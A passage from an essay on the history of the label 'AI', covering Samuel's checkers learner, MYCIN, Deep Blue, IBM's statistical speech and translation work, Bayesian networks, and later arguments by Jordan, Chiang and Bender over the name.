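It did so largely by playing against itself, as two players whom Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after each move. Suppose Alpha had scored a position at +2, and a move later its look-ahead search gave +6. The later score took more of the game into account, so the program treated the earlier one as too low. It then tended to give more weight to the features that had counted in Alpha's favour and less to those that had counted against it. If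 Alpha won the game, Beta took over its weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a bad set of values. The program also dropped features that contributed little and tried others from the list.

Samuel reported that a computer could learn in this way to play better than its programmer after only eight or ten hours of machine time. But he had written the list of features himself. He wanted the program to invent its own, but admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do this. Networks with several adjustable layers later made it possible.

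He knew about neural networks and chose not to use them. He expected them to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines, but thought practical devices were a long way off. His own method had to be reprogrammed for each new task, but it worked on the computers of the day.

Nobody took the program's learning as a reason to exclude it from AI. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman asked Samuel for a paper for *Computers and Thought* (1963), the first anthology of AI research. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* credits him with coining the term "machine learning", although pattern recognition researchers were already using it. Machine learning may have had other roots, but it was part of AI from the start. Excluding a system from AI because it is "only machine learning" would also exclude Samuel's program, one of the field's first showpieces.

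### Rules from experts

An expert system applies rules that programmers have drawn from specialists in some subject. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections. It eventually had about 500 rules. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives rule 36 as an example:

- *If* the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the dye in a standard laboratory test), *and* it is rod-shaped, *and* it grows without oxygen,
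- *then* there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides, a kind of bacterium.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Suppose the doctor is sure of the dye test and the oxygen result, but only 0.8 confident about the shape. The program takes the lowest of the three, 0.8, and multiplies it by 0.6, which gives 0.48 in favour of bacteroides. MYCIN calculates with numbers, as a statistical method does, but people supplied the rules and their strengths. The program did not estimate them from patient records.

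Like the Logic Theorist, MYCIN worked backwards. To make an identification, it collected every rule whose conclusion named an organism, then tried to establish each rule's conditions from other rules, asking the doctor when it couldn't. The doctor could also ask why it had reached a conclusion. In one exchange van Melle reproduces, a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, and it cited a rule that required the organism to be round, which this one wasn't.

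### IBM's answer about Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which had minimax search at its core, also had its origins in AI. It grew out of Deep Thought, which Murray Campbell and others built at Carnegie Mellon University. Campbell told Scientific American that he was working there "on artificial intelligence more generally" and that the chess machine was a side project. Kasparov, the world champion, beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the machine examined 200 million positions a second in the May 1997 rematch and won 3.5–2.5.

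Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, noticed that IBM's extensive website for the matches hardly mentioned AI. He found one exception in a list of frequently asked questions, where IBM answered "no" to the question "Does Deep Blue use artificial intelligence?"

Korf read IBM's explanation as equating AI with the simulation of human intelligence. By that definition, IBM was right that Deep Blue did not use AI, since no human examines 200 million positions a second. But Korf objected that AI had long included methods that nobody thought modeled human psychology, and that if any technique deserves to be called AI, minimax with pruning and an evaluation function does. IBM did credit expert systems on its website, because Deep Blue had a book of opening moves. Korf pointed out that the book was a table of stored moves, not a set of rules, and was useful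 only at the start of a game.

He thought IBM denied that Deep Blue used AI for marketing reasons. AI had a poor reputation by then, partly because researchers had been promising since about 1960 to beat the world champion within ten years. The timing supports his explanation, because his paper describes the 1997 rematch as a future event, so IBM was already making the denial before the machine had won a match against Kasparov.

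IBM has since reversed its position, and its history pages now present Deep Blue as part of the story of AI. One page wrongly implies that it was a neural network. IBM had retired the machine to the Smithsonian after the match, so it changed the label without changing the machine. The label is still not settled, since European Commission guidelines now exclude minimax chess programs from the legal definition of an AI system.

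### Expert systems after the boom

Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that in the 1980s people used "expert system" for anything that automated a complex process with coded rules. Then sales slumped, and investors stopped funding AI companies. Teams inside large firms could no longer expect to gain money or respect by using the term. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. During the 1990s the software industry rebranded the same basic idea as "business logic", or business rules. A bank's rule to refuse a loan when the repayments would exceed a third of the applicant's income has the same if-then form as MYCIN's rule 36.

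On a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, described a worst case in which the money disappears and everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". Haigh judges that all of this had happened by 1989.

Korf describes a different way that fields left AI. Expert systems, computer vision, speech understanding and robotics had acquired their own conferences and journals, and many people in them no longer thought of themselves as AI researchers. He complained that if the successful branches kept leaving, AI would be left with its failures and unproven new work. AI researchers caused some of this separation themselves. Bolter, writing in *Daedalus* in 1984, thought that industrial robots had become "too practical to merit the interest" of many AI specialists.

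The vendors Haigh describes dropped the name "AI" because AI had failed in the market, while the specialists Korf describes dropped it because their branch had succeeded. Both groups had understandable reasons, but neither had discovered anything about if-then rules that made the rules less like AI.

### The AI effect as an argument

Many people would attribute these departures to the AI effect, though its best-known statements are about what counts as thinking or intelligence rather than what counts as AI. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016), the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" said, "That's not thinking". The computer scientist Larry Tesler made a similar remark around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever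 hasn't been done yet, but in *CV* he gives his actual words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was referring to people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore say that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

The critics McCorduck described denied that a program was thinking, while those Tesler described denied that it was intelligent. A person can agree with both groups about Deep Blue and still call it AI. Tesler's remark was about human vanity, but the misquotation makes it about the label "AI".

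Defenders of a new system can use the AI effect to argue that, because critics dismissed checkers and chess programs once they worked, we should discount critics who dismiss the new system too. The argument does expose a bad habit. Someone who held in 1970 that beating the world chess champion would take intelligence, and in 1997 that it took none, should have a reason for the change other than that a machine did it.

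Sometimes, however, people have a good reason to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence. Before Deep Blue, they could reasonably expect that a machine able to beat Kasparov would need judgement and knowledge that would be useful elsewhere. Fast search and a good evaluation function turned out to be enough, so people who changed their minds for this reason had learned something about chess. Haigh's column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that the techniques that mastered chess had little relevance to other tasks. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* suggests marvelling at how much machines accomplish "without any genuine intelligence".

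McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, reports that after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, many commentators denied it had any intelligence because it searched "blindly" through millions of sequences of moves. He thought this was a fallacy, because any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, as the firing of a single neuron presumably isn't. A grandmaster's skill might come mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. We would call it insight because the right position just occurs to him, but a computer that laboriously checked the same 10,000 would look as blind as Deep Blue.

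McDermott still agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to be really intelligent, but he called it "a little bit" intelligent. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won.

The complaint about blindness would count against any machine whose workings we can inspect, whatever it achieved. Another machine might escape the complaint about narrowness by doing things Deep Blue could not. That complaint is also a fair lesson to draw from chess, so I think those who revised their view were mostly right about intelligence.

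That lesson is no reason to stop calling chess programs AI. They still meet Minsky's definition, because a person needs intelligence to play chess well. Shannon was writing about computer chess in 1950, before the field of AI had a name. A method can also succeed without losing the label, as theorem proving has, from the Logic Theorist to the AI-made proofs of 2026.

### Did these programs work in the right way?

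Critics who apply the mechanism test to LLMs usually ask for reasoning, a model of the world or understanding. The older programs meet some of these requirements. Every line of a Logic Theorist proof follows from earlier lines by a valid rule, although the program had no information about what a variable such as p might stand for. Deep Blue had an exact model of the chessboard and its legal moves, and could work out the consequences of moves that nobody had ever played. Its engineers had supplied that model, and it covered nothing beyond the board. MYCIN could trace a diagnosis back through its rules, but it represented a patient only as a list of values.

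If AI requires explicit reasoning, these programs qualify, and a critic can fairly ask whether LLMs do anything comparable. If it requires learning from experience, Samuel's program qualifies but MYCIN does not, and if it requires understanding, none of them qualify.

They do little better if the requirement is to work as people do. Haigh describes AI as a fuzzy term for technologies with little inherent connection to cognition, and he gives twentieth-century AI and today's AI the same entry in a table comparing them, "loose connection of tech to cognition". This describes most of what the field built well, but it gives too little credit to founders such as Newell and Simon, who compared their General Problem Solver with people.

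Even so, the field did not require a program to resemble human thought to count as AI. Feigenbaum and Feldman's 1963 anthology has a separate section on "simulation of cognitive processes" and includes game-playing programs elsewhere. A critic who excludes LLMs because they do not think as people do would also have to exclude Deep Blue, for the reason IBM gave in 1997.

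## Statistical speech recognition and translation at IBM

From 1972, a research group at IBM worked on programs that transcribed speech, and later on programs that translated French. Like LLMs, these programs relied on estimates of how likely one word is to follow others, and the group coined the term "language model". Of the older methods, this is the nearest ancestor of the LLM, but IBM did not regard the work as AI, and it later distanced Deep Blue from AI too.

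Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through unreliable channels. As a student at MIT he sat in on Noam Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser would not let him until he finished his doctorate. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM took up speech recognition because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing purpose, and speech seemed likely to need a lot of computing power. He came for a summer job and was running the group by the end of the summer.

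### Choosing the likeliest words

A speech recogniser has a recording and needs the words that most probably produced it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the words given the sound equals P(words) × P(sound | words), divided by the probability of the sound. The last quantity is the same whichever words the program considers, so it can ignore it and choose the word string that maximises

P(words) × P(sound | words)

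The language model gives the first factor, the probability that someone would say those words. What the group called the acoustic model gives the second, the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound.

Suppose a speaker says "the mail has come", but the recording sounds slightly more like "the nail has come". The acoustic model might give "nail" 0.03 and "mail" 0.02. If the language model gives the sentence with "mail" a probability of 0.0006 and the one with "nail" 0.00001, multiplying the two models' numbers gives 0.000012 for "mail" and 0.0000003 for "nail". The program chooses "mail" because its product is 40 times larger, although the program stores no facts about letters or nails. Separating the two models also lets developers build the language model from written text, which is much easier to collect than recordings.

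The group began with sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The grammar chose words at random, so the researchers knew the exact probability of every sentence. Around 1978 they moved to real office correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to estimate those probabilities. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, had told them not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, suggested counting words instead.

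### A language model made by counting

An n-gram is a run of n words. An n-gram language model estimates the probability of each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from a collection of text. IBM used trigrams, which predict a word from the previous two, but bigrams, or pairs, show how the method works. Take three training sentences:

- The dog chased the cat.
- The cat saw the dog.
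- The dog saw the bird.

"The" occurs six times, and "dog" comes next in three of them, so P(dog | the) is 3/6, or 0.5. Similarly, P(cat | the) is 2/6. "Dog" occurs three times and "saw" follows it once, so P(saw | dog) is 1/3. "The" always follows "saw". Given its first word, the sentence "the dog saw the cat" therefore has a probability of

1/2 × 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/18, or about 0.056

The model gives this sentence a reasonable probability even though it isn't one of the three training sentences. But it gives "the cat chased the dog" a probability of zero, because "chased" never follows "cat" in the training text, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The recogniser would therefore always get that sentence wrong.

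More text helps but cannot solve the problem. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion different trigrams, so even 100 million words of text must leave out more than 99.9% of them. Most of the missing trigrams are nonsense, but some are ordinary English.

The IBM group's first remedy was to mix the counts for longer runs of words with the counts for shorter ones, a form of what statisticians call smoothing. For pairs, the formula might be

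P(chased | cat) = 0.8 × (share of "cat" followed by "chased") + 0.2 × (share of all words that are "chased")

"Chased" is one of the 15 words in the training text, so the result is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/15, or about 0.013 instead of zero. Smoothing every pair in the same way gives "the cat chased the dog" a probability of about 0.0015, given its first word. The weights must add up to 1, and Jelinek's group had a method for finding the best ones.

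They also needed a great deal of text when little of it was digital. Xiaochang Li, a media scholar at Stanford who interviewed members of the group, explains in Issues in Science and Technology's *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* that much of it came from the antitrust case the US government brought against IBM in 1969. IBM had a warehouse full of keypunch operators type more than 100,000 pages of witness testimony onto punched cards, which produced a collection of about 100 million words. By 1984 the group had a working system, Tangora, named after a champion typist. It could transcribe sentences from the 5,000-word vocabulary if the reader had trained it on their own voice and paused between words.

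### The same formula for French

Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer used their walks after lunch to discuss where else the method might work. They settled on two candidates, the stock market and translation, and the group began work on translation in 1987. To translate a French sentence, the program chooses the English sentence that maximises

P(English) × P(French | English)

This is the speech formula applied to translation. It treats the French as a garbled version of something the writer first thought in English, just as the recogniser treats a recording as a garbled version of a text. The Canadian parliament published its proceedings in both languages, so the group had many matching sentences from which to estimate how English words turn into French ones. The language model then helps put the English words in order. For "la maison bleue", a word-by-word translation gives "the house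 blue", but "the blue house" is much more common in English text.

None of the researchers spoke French when they started. Several took a course near Grand Central Station that promised to teach the language in two weeks.

### "The crude force of computers"

Linguists had distrusted this kind of counting since 1957, when Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he concluded that any statistical model would reject both for the same reason, although only the first is grammatical. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in an obituary, *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), that this is not true of every statistical model.

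The toy model shows why. Without smoothing, "the cat chased the dog" and its reversal, "dog the chased cat the", both get a probability of zero, as Chomsky would expect. With smoothing, the reversal gets a probability of about 0.000002, given its first word. It is more than 600 times less likely than the original because the original contains three familiar word pairs and the reversal contains none. The word-pair counts preserve some effects of grammar even though the model has no concept of it.

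AI researchers had a different objection. Many of them treated intelligence as applied logic. Liberman recalls that Ken Church, a student at MIT in the late 1970s, quoted a professor in the AI laboratory as saying, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Church later became a leading advocate of statistical methods.

The most quoted attack is an anonymous review, dated 1 March 1988, of the group's first translation paper for COLING, an international conference on computational linguistics. The reviewer wrote that by 1950 researchers had universally recognised the statistical approach as mistaken, that "the crude force of computers is not science", and that the paper was beyond the scope of the conference.

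Jelinek called this a rejection, but the conference accepted the paper, and *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) appears in its proceedings. For *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation*, Way obtained the review from Peter Brown, the 1988 paper's first author, who had kept it on his office wall. Way also looked up the history that the reviewer cited. According to that history, researchers had quickly rejected the mathematician Warren Weaver's 1949 idea of treating translation as code-breaking, but Weaver had also proposed using probability, and that idea remained open. The reviewer had some reason for caution, since the group conceded in the abstract that they could not yet provide any examples of translation.

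Brown presented the work to translation researchers the same year. Pierre Isabelle, who was there, told Way that people shook their heads and grunted in disbelief throughout the talk, and that few could follow the technical part. Isabelle remembered Brown predicting, perhaps on that occasion, that statistics would eradicate rule-based translation. Brown denied it, saying he had wanted to provoke a debate and that linguistics had an enormous role to play.

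Jelinek's group was less hostile to linguistics than his best-known remark suggests. "Every time I fire a linguist, my system's performance improves," he used to say, though Brown told Way that Jelinek was talking about speech, not translation. In 1987, the group was paying the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of many English sentences, because the researchers were "sure" that a grammatical model would beat their trigrams. Jelinek wanted to learn the grammar from examples, as he had learned the word probabilities, instead of asking experts to write it down.

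These critics mostly argued about whether counting words was good science or good linguistics. Hardly anyone was asking whether it was AI.

### Inside one AI programme and outside another

The US defence research agency ARPA classified speech recognition as AI. In 1971 it launched a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research, at $3 million a year. Li's book *Divination Engines* describes the programme as "carried out under the broad mandate of artificial intelligence research" (quoted in Green's 2026 review). Allen Newell helped to set its goals, which included recognising 1,000 words. Most of the teams gave their programs explicit rules about language. IBM attended the meetings but did not compete.

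Thomas Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that IBM did not think of Jelinek's work as AI. IBM had been unenthusiastic about the field for some time. According to National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for it. That may have had some influence, but Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had also written their doctorates in information theory and had no particular reason to call their work AI.

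ARPA classified the statistical approach to speech recognition as AI, but IBM did not. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, built a recogniser called Dragon with funding from ARPA's programme. Like IBM's system, it used hidden Markov models, which assign probabilities to a sequence of unseen states, such as the sounds a speaker intends, and to the signals those states produce. Jelinek thought Dragon was clearly the best of the ARPA systems, though Harpy, which relied on handwritten rules, came closest to the official goals. The Bakers then took their statistical approach to IBM.

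The method gained ground as researchers began to compare systems more carefully. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, had attacked speech researchers as "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" who learned nothing from their failures. His criticism discouraged most American work on speech for years. In 1986 the defence agency, now called DARPA, started a new speech programme in which every team worked on the same task with the same data, and the results were scored automatically. Liberman sees this as an answer to Pierce, because it made exaggerated claims hard to sustain and let small improvements accumulate.

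According to Haigh, statistical parsing, which uses probabilities to work out a sentence's grammatical structure, had entered the mainstream of language processing by about 1992 and was displacing handwritten rules. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), Church, the former MIT student, reproduced two independent surveys of the main computational linguistics meetings and called the shift they showed striking and no longer controversial.

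In a passage that Green quotes, Li argues that the advantage of statistical systems lay more in being the type "that could be tested most effectively" than in being the most effective. The results in translation partly support her argument. Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, found that IBM's purely statistical system had done better than many sceptics had expected but still did not equal SYSTRAN, an older commercial system. The results in speech recognition were more convincing. National Academies Press judged in 1999 that the most effective products used techniques borrowed from mathematics and statistics "rather than more traditional AI techniques".

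### Pearl's Bayesian networks

The same chapter lists another probabilistic method, the Bayesian network, among the advances that AI had brought to market. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed these networks in the 1980s and described them in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. In a Bayesian network, each node stands for something that may or may not be true, and arrows show which things directly affect others.

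The smallest useful network has two nodes, with an arrow from "flu" to "fever". It needs three numbers:

- 10% of patients have flu.
- 80% of patients with flu have a fever.
- 10% of patients without flu have a fever.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have flu. Of those, 80 have a fever, as do 90 of the 900 patients without flu. The probability of flu is 80 out of 170, or about 47%, for a patient with a fever, and 20 out of 830, or about 2%, for a patient without one. The network's arrow runs from flu, the cause, to fever, the effect, but the calculation lets a doctor reason in the other direction. Larger networks repeat this kind of update across many connected nodes as new evidence arrives.

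This is Bayes' rule again. The 10% corresponds to P(words) in IBM's formula, and the 80% corresponds to P(sound | words). One could draw IBM's recogniser as a two-node network with an arrow from words to sound.

Yet AI researchers took up Pearl's method within a few years. Stuart Russell compared its importance for probability to that of George Boole's work for logic, and wrote that leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps had adopted the probabilistic approach. He and Peter Norvig emphasized it in their 1995 textbook, whose subtitle, *A Modern Approach*, reflected the change. Microsoft used Bayesian networks in the Office 97 assistant to estimate when a user needed help and how likely the user was to mind the interruption.

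### Why AI welcomed Pearl's method first

Pearl was already established in AI through his work on heuristic search, which the chess programs relied on. He also addressed a problem that AI researchers recognised. Expert systems such as MYCIN had to reason from uncertain evidence, and their certainty factors came from rules of thumb. Pearl offered a consistent way to handle that uncertainty. Jelinek's group had no such connections to the field, and its success suggested that AI researchers might not need to encode knowledge about language at all.

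The numbers in the two methods also mean different things. The nodes in the flu network represent things in the world, so a doctor can dispute the 80%, follow the effect of changing it, and trace a conclusion back to the relationships behind it. In the toy language model, P(saw | dog) = 1/3 reflects only how often "saw" followed "dog", and doesn't represent dogs or seeing. Pearl has dismissed current data-driven methods as "just fitting a curve to data".

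If AI requires a program to represent knowledge and reason with it, that is a good reason to accept Pearl's networks and exclude trigrams, and a better one than IBM's organisation chart. But this requirement is a version of the mechanism test, and the field had not applied it consistently. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron would also fail it, although the Dartmouth proposal included "neuron nets".

A program also did not have to work as people do to count as AI, as the chess programs show. Jelinek took the same view of his own machines, saying in 1987 that a flying machine should fly "as an airplane does", without flapping its wings.

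The task test favours including IBM's systems. The Dartmouth list included using language, and Pierce had argued that general speech recognition was impossible without intelligence and a knowledge of language close to a native speaker's. By the late 1990s, programs based on the statistical approach were transcribing continuous speech on ordinary personal computers. Pierce was wrong about what a machine needed, but Marvin Minsky's definition of AI requires only that the task take intelligence when a person does it, and Pierce believed that speech recognition did.

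Li suggests that translation caused more trouble than speech because it lacked what she calls the "alibi of acoustics". Engineers could explain a speech recogniser's lack of linguistic knowledge by treating sound as a matter of signal processing. A translator has text at both ends, so a statistical program that produced even a passable translation had done, without using meaning, a task that linguists thought required it. People now make the same complaint about LLMs, which replace the table of word counts with a neural network.

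The method's origins are closer to AI than IBM's classification implies. Li, in an excerpt from *Divination Engines*, traces it to the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who in 1913 tested his theory of linked events by predicting successive letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Claude Shannon then used Markov's chains in his theory of communication, which was the basis of Jelinek's approach. Several years later, Shannon helped write the Dartmouth proposal.

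People have since come to classify this kind of work as AI. Li's book broadly defines natural language processing as an applied branch of AI, and Bender, who objects to the term, lists the IBM group's translation work among the technologies that people now call AI.

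## How machine learning came to be called AI after 2010

During the 2010s, neural networks became the leading method for recognising speech and images. Most of the people who built them called their work machine learning or deep learning, and many disliked the term "AI". By the early 2020s, their employers, journalists and the public almost always called it AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook had included neural networks since 1995, well before this change in usage.

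### When machine learning researchers avoided "AI"

Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to revive neural networks in the 1980s, called his work on networks with many layers "deep learning". Thomas Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that in 2009 Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft to transcribe speech using these networks. Within months, he and two graduate students matched a system that the company had been developing for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, which tested how well programs recognised what was in a photograph. AlexNet easily beat every other entry, including programs with specialised algorithms that researchers had refined for years.

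Researchers and companies usually promoted this work as machine learning, deep learning or big data. Haigh thinks that the failures of the 1980s had left a stigma on the name "AI". Symbolic researchers still dominated groups such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), so neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. Their own conference, now called NeurIPS, had begun in 1987 and by the 2010s was much larger than AAAI's. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

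Wooldridge later wrote that many machine learning experts "would be surprised and possibly irritated" to have their work labelled AI, because they associated the term with a long list of failed ideas. Haigh, who quotes this in a Communications of the ACM column, thinks it may have been true when Wooldridge wrote it but was no longer true by the time his book came out in 2021.

Willison recalled in January 2024 that, five to ten years earlier, people building with these technologies had tended to avoid the term "AI". Appleton writes in *Empty Pointers and Constellations of AI* that using the term suggests that a speaker doesn't know much about the industry, since insiders name particular techniques. One exception was IBM's Watson, which beat the human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It was called AI, although it worked by finding passages that were statistically similar to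 the clue.

Haigh's other evidence is a graph from Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often phrases appear in books. It shows "machine learning" rising so steeply in the 2010s that it overtook both "artificial intelligence" and "computer science". This is good evidence that the boom began under the name "machine learning", but weaker evidence of a later renaming. If writers had swapped one term for the other, "machine learning" should have fallen as "artificial intelligence" rose, but both rose sharply over roughly the same eight years. The case for a renaming depends more on the recollections of people such as Wooldridge and Willison, which agree with one another but don't measure how often each term was used.

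The new usage also changed how people describe the past. Bender, who objects to the term "AI", lists NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning among the AI field's prominent conferences and dates both to the 1980s. But many early NeurIPS attendees went there partly because they did not feel at home at AI conferences.

### Why the old name came back

The computer industry often gives old ideas new names. O'Reilly's *Rebranding Data* lists successive names for data analysis: "predictive analytics", "big data", "data science", "machine learning" and "AI". It treats them as overlapping labels for much the same thing. Some practitioners accept this, including a HackerNoon writer who does not mind the industry using "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably. But "AI" was an odd name to adopt, because it was decades old and had a reputation for failure. Haigh points out that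 this time the industry used an old name to promote new technologies.

He is convinced that the explanation lies in popular culture. "Machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical, while nearly everyone knows artificial intelligence from films, books and games. He imagines that people warned that "large language models will kill us all" would ask how, but that they wouldn't need to ask if the warning were about artificial intelligence, because they have seen *The Terminator*.

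There is some evidence that the public thought of AI this way. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) cites a British survey in which 622 people described AI in their own words. A quarter of them (155) treated it as another word for robots.

A name can spread without deliberate marketing. Glyph Lefkowitz, the programmer who accused marketers of exploiting the public's confusion, also told Willison that much of the deception was unintentional. Once customers, journalists and competitors all call a sector "AI", a company that insists on "LLMs" or "machine learning" will struggle to get its own description accepted.

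Science fiction made the name "AI" attractive, but it doesn't explain why companies adopted the name when they did. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and audiences knew it just as well in the years when researchers avoided the name.

A revived ambition to build general intelligence explains more of the timing. Haigh credits Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, with popularising talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a goal AI researchers had gradually distanced themselves from. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, for example, gave AI the more modest aims of making computers more useful and understanding the principles that make intelligence possible. People who founded companies to build a human-like intelligence had an obvious reason to call their work AI. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, also used the name but considered the idea of AGI meaningless.

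The remaining explanation is that neural networks began to succeed at tasks AI researchers had worked on for decades. Games had been a central topic since the 1950s, and DeepMind's program for the board game Go beat the best human players. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal had included using language among its goals. Haigh describes these successes but gives them too little weight when he explains the name. The successes removed the main reason for avoiding the name, since neural networks were no longer likely to become another failed idea.

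The advances of 2009 and 2012 went under other names, so success alone doesn't explain the return of the term "AI" either. Programs that could hold a conversation seem to have brought it back. Willison thinks the term returned because LLMs and other generative models felt "a little bit closer to the sci-fi version". Haigh finds that anyone at his university who mentions artificial intelligence almost certainly means generative AI, while protein folding now gets less attention despite contributing to a Nobel prize. Most plausibly, success made the name respectable again, and conversation made the programs resemble the machines that people knew from fiction.

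This is the opposite of the AI effect, since neural networks gained the name as they became useful.

Haigh describes AI as a brand that people have attached to "a rotating cast of technologies" that are only loosely connected. In a book with Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp, the AI pioneer Luc Steels instead describes AI as an ecosystem in which ideas emerge, change, disappear and sometimes become relevant again decades later, according to their Brussels university, VUB (2026). Neural networks fit his description well. Haigh's account explains why companies wanted the name AI, but it makes the choice look more arbitrary than it was, because "neuron nets" had been part of AI in 1955.

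### Jordan's case for a narrower name

Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, complained in his 2018 essay *Artificial intelligence — the revolution hasn't happened yet* that people were using "AI" for what had long been called machine learning. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) summarises his remedy as toning down the hype and developing the field as a human-centred engineering discipline.

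Jordan restated the argument in a 2021 interview, part of which appears in Slashdot's *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*. He thinks that imitating human thought is neither the only goal of machine learning nor the best one. Machine learning can also extend what people can do, as a search engine does by organising the web, or provide new services by combining data from many sources. A program that predicts which hospital wards will run short of beds, for instance, may be very valuable without imitating a nurse's thinking. Jordan worried that the name "AI" led people to believe that "some kind of intelligent thought in computers" was responsible for the progress and was competing with humans.

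Other machine learning researchers had similar complaints. In the Observer Research Foundation's *Your AI versus my AI*, Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University warned about "muddled definitions" and public discussion that swung between utopia and doomsday instead of examining the technology.

Jordan's objection is strongest against the uses of machine learning that were most common when he wrote, such as forecasting demand or recommending products, because calling those AI suggests that their purpose is to imitate a mind. The objection is much weaker against chatbots, because LLMs imitate human writing. Even someone who reserves "AI" for attempts to imitate human abilities has a reason to include them. Jordan also said in 2021 that computers had no intelligent thought, but people can dispute that judgement about the systems of the time without disputing his definition.

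Jordan's proposal had little effect on usage. Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, thinks Jordan was right to complain but observes that the world went in a completely different direction.

### Chiang's "applied statistics"

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang wanted to replace the name "artificial intelligence". In an interview with Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*, quoted by Gruber (2023), he repeated a joke from Twitter in which someone asks what artificial intelligence is and someone else answers, "A poor choice of words in 1954." When Murgia asked what he would call it, he immediately said "applied statistics".

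In a longer extract quoted by Grimmett, Chiang called it "genuinely amazing" that such results can come from a statistical analysis of a large body of text, but he didn't think this made the programs intelligent. He suspected that nobody used his term because it was "not as sexy". He also objected to engineers and journalists saying that a chatbot "learns", "understands" or "knows", and to chatbots calling themselves "I", because this language leads people to see signs of sentience where he thought there were none.

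Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni develop this complaint in more recent work, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). They call the problem "strategic polysemy". Terms such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent" have a narrow technical meaning and a broader human one, and people can use both at once. A company might advertise a model's "introspection" in the human sense, then retreat to the technical sense when challenged.

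The criticism that "AI" makes calculation sound like thought also applies to "machine learning", the name critics usually want to restore. *In ML, everyone's Humpty Dumpty* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that people in machine learning almost always say "learning" where a statistician would say "estimation", and describes neural networks as "just a GPU-friendly form of non-linear regression". (GPUs are the graphics chips on which most neural networks run.)

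In a reply to Chiang in Communications of the ACM, Haigh agrees that people have used AI as a fuzzy marketing term, and that most systems now sold under the name model the statistics of large collections of data. But he thinks Chiang is "quite wrong" to imply that AI has been statistical since the 1950s. The approaches that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s, such as handwritten rules, were not based on statistics or probability.

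Haigh is right that "applied statistics" cannot replace "artificial intelligence" as the name of the field, because it would leave out most of the field's first thirty years. It would also include much that nobody calls AI, such as opinion polls and drug trials. Chiang could answer that he only wanted a better name for today's chatbots. His phrase may accurately describe how they work, but a system can be both applied statistics and AI, as a spam filter arguably is.

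### Bender's argument against the whole category

Bender goes further than Jordan or Chiang. She claims that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies, an objection to selling any product under that name.

Her argument starts from the variety of programs that people call AI. She lists programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or Go, translate, transcribe speech, make recommendations, match photographs of the same person, and generate text and images. She also includes programs that purport to tell from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal. Some of these use similar components, but she maintains that they are separate systems, each built for its own purpose.

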